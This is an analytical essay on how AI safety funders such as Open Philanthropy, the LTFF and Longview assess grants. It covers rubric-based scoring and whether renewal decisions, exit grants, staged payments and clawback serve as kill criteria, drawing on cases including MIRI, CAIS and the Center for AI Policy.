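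His argument is mainly about grants for AI governance, meaning work on laws and policies. A funder fighting malaria can see where infections fell and gradually learn which grants work. AI governance funders can't learn this way, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and once it happens it is too late to choose better grants. They could measure intermediate results instead, but Green-Lowe found no sign that they had agreed on which ones. He also looked up the grantmaking staff of five funders and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. In his view, the funders had not learned good methods from their own experience or from more experienced grantmakers.

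He wanted them to borrow the written scoring rubric he knew from annual grant competitions for homelessness services, which he had worked on for five years in about 30 US counties. A programme that moved people into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them earn more. When a result couldn't be counted, the rubric described the desired result in detail, and several independent judges scored the programme against that description. Everyone could see the final scores.

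Green-Lowe would let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He thought this would stop people from funding whatever appealed to them and finding reasons afterwards. It would also let outsiders argue with the weights. He criticised one foundation's rubric for giving five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project was needed, and he could do so only because the foundation had published it.

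Townsend's review supports part of this. Longview had no standard measure of a grant's benefits and no fixed bar. It ranked its options informally and funded the best. Townsend raised this as a possible weakness, but Longview persuaded him that a formal bar would take a lot of work to maintain and that Longview made few enough grants to compare them directly. Longview did have a standard set of questions, covering the case against a grant among other things, though its staff did not always answer all of them. Green-Lowe had only Longview's website and letters, so he may have underestimated how structured its process was.

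The LTFF and SFF also use numbers, but a single score from -5 to +5 doesn't show whether a manager liked the applicant's plan or their track record, which is the sort of detail Green-Lowe wanted.

### Gaming and disagreement

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets invite gaming. For example, if a funder counts meetings with congressional staff, lobbyists will arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the rubric came close to measuring what it wanted. He also said that restaurants wash their dishes because inspectors check, and nobody calls this gaming.

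The restaurant example works because clean dishes are part of what the inspector wants. A meeting with a congressional aide is valuable only if it eventually changes something, so anyone who scores its "quality" has to guess whether it will. That brings back the personal judgment that the rubric was supposed to limit. The risk of gaming is a reason not to publish the targets in advance, but grantmakers can still write down their criteria privately, since applicants can't aim at a target they haven't seen.

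An LTFF manager told him instead that the fund deliberately had managers with different principles and so had no universal criteria. The manager also doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but the county competitions have them. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could publish their own. He is right that they could do this despite disagreeing, and separate records would be especially useful if managers look for different things, because the fund could later see whose judgment had held up best.

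A shared rubric could, however, seriously harm hits-based giving. Suppose a funder scores each project out of five for its chance of success and out of five for how large that success would be.

| Project | Chance of success | Good done if it succeeds | Expected value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 10 units | 9 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Long shot | 5% | 1,000 units | 50 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The safe project scores higher even though the long shot has more than five times its expected value. Multiplying the points makes this worse (10 against 5), because a five-point scale can't show that one success is a hundred times larger than another. The funder would have to estimate how large each success would actually be.

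An LTFF manager once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could use micro-dooms to measure how much a project reduces risk. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and went back to qualitative judgment. Green-Lowe thought that if funders can't even guess the order of magnitude, they don't know enough to pick individual grants.

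Green-Lowe's claim goes too far. A machine learning researcher can often tell which of two interpretability proposals is better without knowing how many micro-dooms either would avert. The claim is stronger when the choice is between research and lobbying. Funders already compare the two in some way when they divide their money between them, and it would help to see how.

### Whether a rubric would help funders learn

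Scarce feedback is the most serious difficulty for both sides. Funders distrust precise scores because of it, and Green-Lowe thinks funders need better procedures for the same reason. But if nobody can observe which grants reduced the risk, nobody can check whether a rubric has the right weights either. A funder with the wrong weights would make the same mistake every time, and its files would look consistent to a reviewer.

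Funders could still use a rubric to learn about results that appear sooner. Suppose a fund scored 200 applicants on their experience before funding them, and 70 of the 100 with high scores finished their projects, compared with 50 of the 100 with low scores. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the fund would have good reason to think its experience score predicts who finishes. If three of the high scorers and one of the low scorers produced a hit, that difference could easily be luck. Within a few years, the fund might know a lot about which applicants finish their projects but still very little about which ones do important work.

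A rubric also would not settle a disagreement about what counts as success, such as the one between Greenblatt and Laing over the OpenAI grant, but it might show exactly where they differed.

Green-Lowe estimated that designing and explaining rubrics would cost about half a percent of the money granted, or at least $600,000 a year for Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants. A private trial would be much cheaper. Managers could score every application on four or five factors, keep the scores of rejected applications, and check what became of both the funded and rejected projects three years later. The Transformative AI Fund has only just started making grants, so it could do this almost from the start, and Giving What We Can could read the scores when it reviews the fund in 2027.

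## Whether renewal decisions work as kill criteria

Few funders publish grades for their past grants, but every funder has to decide which grantees to keep supporting. If funders reliably stopped paying for research that wasn't working, the field could drop its bad ideas without anyone publishing an evaluation. A kill criterion serves the same purpose more openly, because a team agrees beforehand on what result would make it drop a method, such as failure on every model above a certain size.

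Grants seem well suited to kill criteria. A project inside a university or a company tends to continue until somebody takes the unpleasant step of stopping it. A one-year grant ends by itself, and the grantee must persuade the funder to renew it. The LTFF funded Logan Smith's team through six-month grants, for example, so it had three opportunities to stop without cancelling a grant. But good grants expire as well as bad ones, so the end of a grant is not a judgment of the research.

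### Four tests

A renewal decision works as a kill criterion to the extent that the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did the funder state beforehand what would make it stop?
- Did the decision turn on the results of the work?
- Did the work end when the funder refused?
- Did the research agenda end too, rather than only one organisation's part in it?

A funder that hasn't stated a condition for renewal can find a reason to continue after almost any result. If it refuses to renew because its budget was cut, the refusal isn't evidence about the research. If another funder takes over the grant, the first funder saves money but the project continues.

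Ending an agenda isn't always desirable. An interpretability researcher may fail because he is disorganised, and that is no reason for others to give up interpretability.

### Ought and other early renewals

In April 2019 the LTFF made a second grant to Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put ideas from AI alignment into practical use. The fund wrote that its reasoning was "largely the same" as in the previous round, about five months earlier, and reprinted its old comments. It found Ought's approach interesting and its team strong, and thought Ought was limited more by hiring than by funding. The only new reason was that Ought got almost all its funding from two sources and wanted to add others.

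The fund stated no condition for stopping and gave no sign that results affected its decision. That was hardly negligent, since five months is too short for a young organisation to show much. But the new reason works against using renewal as a kill criterion, because an organisation with several funders can survive losing one of them, whether that funder was right or wrong to stop.

Two other entries from that round show a little more attention to results. The fund had previously paid someone to run an AI safety "unconference", and Oliver Habryka reported good testimonials and was happy with that grant overall. But the new grant was for the same person to study machine learning, and a successful event is weak evidence of how well someone will study. Habryka said the new grant was probably the one he felt least confident about.

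He came closer to setting a renewal condition for Tegan McCaslin, the forecasting researcher. He wrote that if she asked in six months for more money for solo research, he would want to spend much more time reading her work and understanding how she chose her questions. He did not commit to approving or rejecting such a request.

### MIRI from 2016 to 2020

Before making its first grant to the AI safety group MIRI, Open Philanthropy reviewed the group's research unusually thoroughly. MIRI's agenda, called Agent Foundations, was a set of highly theoretical problems about how to design reliable AI systems. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months. According to Open Philanthropy, its technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day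 to compare their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the five pieces together were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. The advisers considered the agenda especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

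MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the review was a poor test for deciding when to stop funding, since good and bad work would probably have received the same verdict.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

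The funder said there was a "strong chance" it would renew the grant after one year, but after two years it would probably carry out a deeper reassessment. To renew at that point, it would likely need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new positive impact. It added that it was unlikely to keep renewing after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

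No other AI safety funder seems to have published anything closer to a kill criterion than Open Philanthropy did for this grant. The criterion was loose, since almost any achievement could count as "some other" impact, but it had a date, and in 2018 an outsider could have asked which of the three outcomes had occurred. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant before that date.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Main reason given for the size |
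|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Showed that it saw value in MIRI without fully endorsing it |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Averaged votes of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Not stated | Averaged votes of a committee |

The 2017 decision did depend partly on results. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the early renewal mainly to a review by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. The reviewer admired MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. No outside academic had reviewed this result in 2016, because it was unpublished and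 MIRI had asked for confidentiality. The earlier review had therefore barely covered the work that changed the decision, and a funder who cut MIRI off in 2016 would have done so without properly assessing that work.

Even then, most of the advisers' opinions and arguments left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. This is a sound hits-based argument, but it is hard to combine with a kill criterion, because a funder can accept that the results so far are poor and still renew if it sees a small chance of a very large success.

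Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added to an earlier three-year grant that had not yet run out. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) mentions no new review of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outsiders read material from several grantees, discussed it, and voted separately on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

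Averaging committee members' votes is a sensible way to decide how much to give, but it makes ending a grantee's funding entirely very unlikely. Suppose four members of a committee vote to give an organisation $2 million and the fifth votes to give nothing. The organisation gets $1.6 million, and would get nothing only if all five members voted to give nothing.

Open Philanthropy said that under this arrangement it was providing less oversight and vetting than it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. Donors who took the renewals as proof that MIRI's research had passed a new review were therefore mistaken.

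The 2020 grant was larger than the other three combined, and Open Philanthropy explained it in almost the same words as the 2019 grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant, so another donor presumably supplied the rest. None of the grant pages after 2016 reports whether the machine learning agenda had produced anything.

### What happened to MIRI afterwards

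Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any later grant to MIRI or a reason for stopping. It disbanded the committee in February 2022. Around the same time, MIRI shifted from technical research, which MIRI (2025) describes as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI.

An outsider can't tell whether Open Philanthropy refused MIRI a renewal, because MIRI may not have asked for one. At the end of 2024, MIRI still had just over two years of reserves and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 (MIRI, 2024).

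MIRI had other supporters. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, including matching funds, followed by $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. SFF had given $3.4 million, and the LTFF about $0.8 million.

MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025 raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million, its best result ever according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Nearly half of the money raised was matching funds. Together with further large donations, the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

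MIRI kept operating after it gave up technical research as its main work. According to the public record, it made this shift because its view of what would help had changed, and no funder's renewal decision appears to have forced it. Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI did not permanently deter it from funding theoretical alignment research. Ten years later, under its new name, it made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, which works on a different kind of theory.

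### Exit grants

Funders sometimes label a grant as the last one. This exit grant gives the organisation time to find other money or close in an orderly way. The label is more informative than silence because outsiders at least know that the funder has decided to leave.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant to CAIS, which does research, field-building and advocacy. Open Philanthropy provided more support in April 2023, then recommended an exit grant of $1,866,559 that October, enough for about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) gives no reason for the exit.

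Poor results do not obviously explain the exit grant. In 2023 CAIS published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which many leading researchers signed. In its review of that year, Open Philanthropy listed the statement among the important developments its funding had helped bring about. By then it had already made the exit grant. CAIS kept operating, and in 2025 it received the $250,000 regrant for AI Frontiers.

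Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records an exit grant of $423,500 to a think tank for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. The grant came 13 months after a first round of support, and again the funder gave no reason for the exit.

Exit grants also make the work more likely to continue, because a year is long enough to approach every other funder. This is good if the funder left because its priorities had changed. If it left because the work was poor, the exit grant mostly gives the organisation time to find a less critical funder. Publishing the reason for leaving would help the next funder but might embarrass the grantee. The original funder could avoid most of the embarrassment by sharing the reason privately, with the grantee's permission, with any funder who asks.

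### The Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe's lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy, closed after Open Philanthropy and Longview declined to fund it in 2025. Both appear to have been refusing first-time requests rather than renewals, because neither funder mentioned an earlier grant in its email and Green-Lowe doesn't describe one. Open Philanthropy had probably considered the group before, though, since it wrote of its "continued sense" of the group's weaknesses.

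The case still shows what happens when funding stops. Green-Lowe says he never learned how many meetings, bill edits or press mentions his funders expected for the roughly $2 million at stake. If he had known in 2023, he might have declined the work as impossible on that budget, or changed the group's activities to meet those expectations. By contrast, the homelessness programmes he used to score could mostly work out from their own figures whether their funding would be renewed.

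Open Philanthropy based its refusal partly on results. In its email, it praised the group's policy ideas but said the group's lobbying record, while better than staff had first thought, was not strong enough. Its other reasons had little to do with the group's performance. Lobbying organisations have few donors because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment in the United States, and several other groups were doing good work. Longview wrote that the group was "doing good work" but that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund.

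The LTFF had refused an application from the group in March 2024 with a standard letter. SFF and Macroscopic Ventures, another AI safety funder, also declined. The group's website and legal entity remain, and Green-Lowe has offered to return if someone funds it.

These refusals ended an organisation but not political advocacy on AI safety, since Open Philanthropy pointed in its email to other groups that were doing it well. According to Green-Lowe, however, one LTFF manager thought advocacy as a whole was unpromising. If every funder had agreed, the refusals might have nearly ended an agenda, but they would have been based more on a general opinion about politics than on the group's results.

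### Apart Research

Apart Research had already received funding from Open Philanthropy, so its case is closer to a failed renewal. When it ran short of money in 2025, it blamed its last-minute fundraising partly on "somewhat limited engagement" from Open Philanthropy throughout Apart's existence. It thought it had been unlucky with the depth of the reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the grantmakers' doubts.

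Green-Lowe reads this as a polite way of saying that Apart never found out why it wasn't getting more funding. That is plausible, but it is only one side's account, and a grantee who disappoints a funder has an incentive to think the review was too shallow.

An outsider can't tell whether Open Philanthropy held back because of poor results or because its staff were too busy. The Manifund regrantors who then kept Apart going may have overridden a considered judgment, perhaps rightly, or they may have rescued a good organisation from a slow process.

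### When funding falls for other reasons

Someone who spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants database in 2024 found that technical AI safety funding, excluding evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. The projection for 2024 was $10.8 million, 83% less than in 2022. Over the same period, evaluations grew to about two thirds of the technical total, largely because of a special call for proposals on benchmarks.

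These figures are rough because the analyst classified most grants by title alone, and warned of errors, and because the public database was becoming less complete. Even so, a researcher who lost a grant in 2024 might easily have concluded that Open Philanthropy no longer believed in interpretability or robustness.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation. He wrote that the team had too few grantmakers and had struggled to hire more. He added that when the staff looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. He was building a new team and expected to publish an open call for applications within months.

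The staffing explanation fits the years after 2022 better than 2022 itself. Spending outside evaluations was highest that year, although there was apparently no full-time technical grantmaker until Ajeya Cotra began making grants in November. Spending then fell after she started, when she was for a time the only person there focused mainly on technical research. The shortage of staff therefore can't be the whole reason, unless the 2022 total included large grants that other teams had handled.

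The money returned once there were more people to spend it. The promised call for proposals offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 grants by Coefficient Giving that year, worth about $400 million across all its AI safety work, and the equivalent of 70 full-time staff. The quick reversal suggests that the earlier fall was not a judgment against technical safety research. Some lines of research may still have lost support permanently, which the totals would not show.

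Green-Lowe suggested handling this kind of gap by keeping grantees at their current funding until the new staff arrive. That would waste some money on weak projects for a few months. But it would also prevent good teams, which are much harder to rebuild than a budget, from breaking up just because nobody had time to read their applications.

Funders can also decline to renew a grant because their own priorities have changed. *An update from Good Ventures* describes its 2024 decision to leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and to stop expanding into new ones by default. The Open Philanthropy staff member who announced the decision apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. These grantees lost their funding because of the causes they worked on, regardless of how well they had done the work.

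The market can have the same effect. Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss. The FTX Future Fund, another large funder of AI safety, collapsed suddenly and left many projects looking for money at once.

A grant may even shrink because another funder has also given money. In the comments under the same review, an anonymous grantee said they received $200,000 in SFF speculation grants while in talks with Open Philanthropy, which then offered them their smaller budget minus the $200,000. An Open Philanthropy employee couldn't identify the case but agreed that it isn't good to deduct all of another funder's money after agreeing to fund something.

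An example with invented numbers shows how much these other causes can obscure the link between losing funding and being a weak project. Suppose that half of all projects are weak, and that a funder with enough money refuses to renew 60% of the weak ones and 10% of the good ones. A project that loses its funding is then 86% likely to be weak. Now suppose the budget shrinks and the funder also drops, at random, half of the projects it would otherwise have renewed. It now refuses 80% of the weak projects and 55% of the good ones, so a refused project is only 59% likely to be weak.

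### Staged payments and clawback

A funder can also put the condition inside the grant by staging the payments, so that the grantee receives part of the money at the start and the rest after meeting agreed criteria. Longview, for example, made part of one grant depend on how the first year went. Staged payments suit projects with a clear product, such as the video game about the stop-button problem. The LTFF could have paid the developer for a playable prototype first.

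The fund's chair said the fund had used staged payments before, and that they might have been a good idea for the game. If he funded something similar again, he would probably try to tie payments to concrete criteria. But agreeing on the criteria is a lot of work, and he thought it could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. He wasn't sure it would be worth the effort.

Whether paying a grant in two stages is worth the extra evaluation time depends on how many projects fail early. The fund's average grant is about $42,000. If the fund pays 40% at the start and the rest only to projects that meet a halfway milestone, and half of them miss it, the fund saves an average of $12,600 per grant. If an evaluation normally takes ten hours, spending another ten to check the milestone is clearly worth it. If only one project in twenty misses the milestone, the fund saves an average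 of $1,260 per grant, or $126 for each extra hour, and might do better to spend the time on another application.

Criteria are also harder to write for research. A researcher who promised two papers on one method may discover after three months that a different method works better. Strict criteria would push the researcher to finish the promised papers anyway, and loose ones would turn the halfway payment into an ordinary renewal decision. An individual living on a stipend also can't easily wait six weeks while someone decides whether they have met a milestone.

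Clawback means taking back money the funder has already paid. The LTFF's grant agreements often allowed this for unsatisfactory progress, but the chair was nervous about doing it unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what satisfactory progress meant. He was much more comfortable doing it when a grantee had spent the money on something else.

A commenter proposed a compromise for the video game grant, in which the fund could treat the money as misused if the developer had produced nothing and hadn't put in a reasonable amount of work, perhaps five or six months full-time. The chair said he would be much more inclined to ask for the money back if he learned that the developer hadn't put in the promised hours. This rule would catch people who take the money and do no work, but it wouldn't stop an honest person from working hard on a bad idea.

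Some grantees end projects on their own initiative. The chair said that people often contacted him to change the purpose of a grant, or to return money when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to end a project early. A funder can easily encourage this by telling grantees that returning money won't count against a later application.

### Renewal as a filter

Renewal decisions have some advantages as a way to end weak projects. Funders have to make them anyway, and the LTFF's managers had the grantee's private progress reports when they decided. Open Philanthropy's investigators often scored their forecasts at this point, which gave them a chance to notice that a grantee had missed its goals. The funder doesn't have to accuse anyone of failure in public, and a person whose project has gone badly may decide not to apply again, so the funder doesn't have to refuse them.

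A funder's refusal to renew a grant may not end the project, because the grantee can apply elsewhere. Suppose a funder renews 90% of good projects and 50% of weak ones. With one funder, half of the weak projects end. If a refused project can apply to three more funders who judge independently and equally well, 94% of the weak projects survive. The great benefit of having several funders is that almost no good project is lost, but renewal decisions then filter out very few weak ones.

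If the other three copy the first, half of the weak projects end, but so does one good project in ten, and nobody corrects the mistake. AI safety funders fall somewhere between copying each other and judging independently. One SFF evaluator, for example, told the Center for AI Policy that he had mainly deferred to what people in Washington told him. Five refusals from independent judges would be strong evidence against the Center, but the five it received are weaker evidence, and the shortage of money for lobbying would have hurt any similar group.

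The effect of a refusal also depends on the project's size. Many regrantors can afford a $40,000 stipend, so one refusal rarely ends a small project. But few funders could have replaced Coefficient Giving as the main supporter of a large organisation in 2025, when *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's AI safety giving at $60 million and Macroscopic's at $30 million.

This is changing quickly. According to the same list, Longview expects to give $350 million in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and Macroscopic $100 million. Some organisations already have several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, names five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, including Coefficient and SFF. As more funders arrive, a refusal by any one of them will end fewer projects, whether good or bad.

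A second funder can be right to rescue a project that the first has dropped, because it may know the field better or care about a result that the first funder ignored. But it should at least find out why the first funder stopped. If the first funder ran out of money, that calls for a different response than if it read the project's papers and found them poor, and the second funder can't tell which happened from a form rejection.

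Funders are also badly placed to end a whole agenda, because they see only the work of the few people they fund. Researchers know sooner when an idea has stopped producing anything. For example, in 2023 Jesse Hoogland's team proposed a test of developmental interpretability that could have given a negative result. A funder could ask every team with a new agenda to write down what result would persuade it to give up. The funder would also have to promise to fund the team's next idea if that result appeared, because otherwise the people best able to end an agenda would lose their salaries by doing so.
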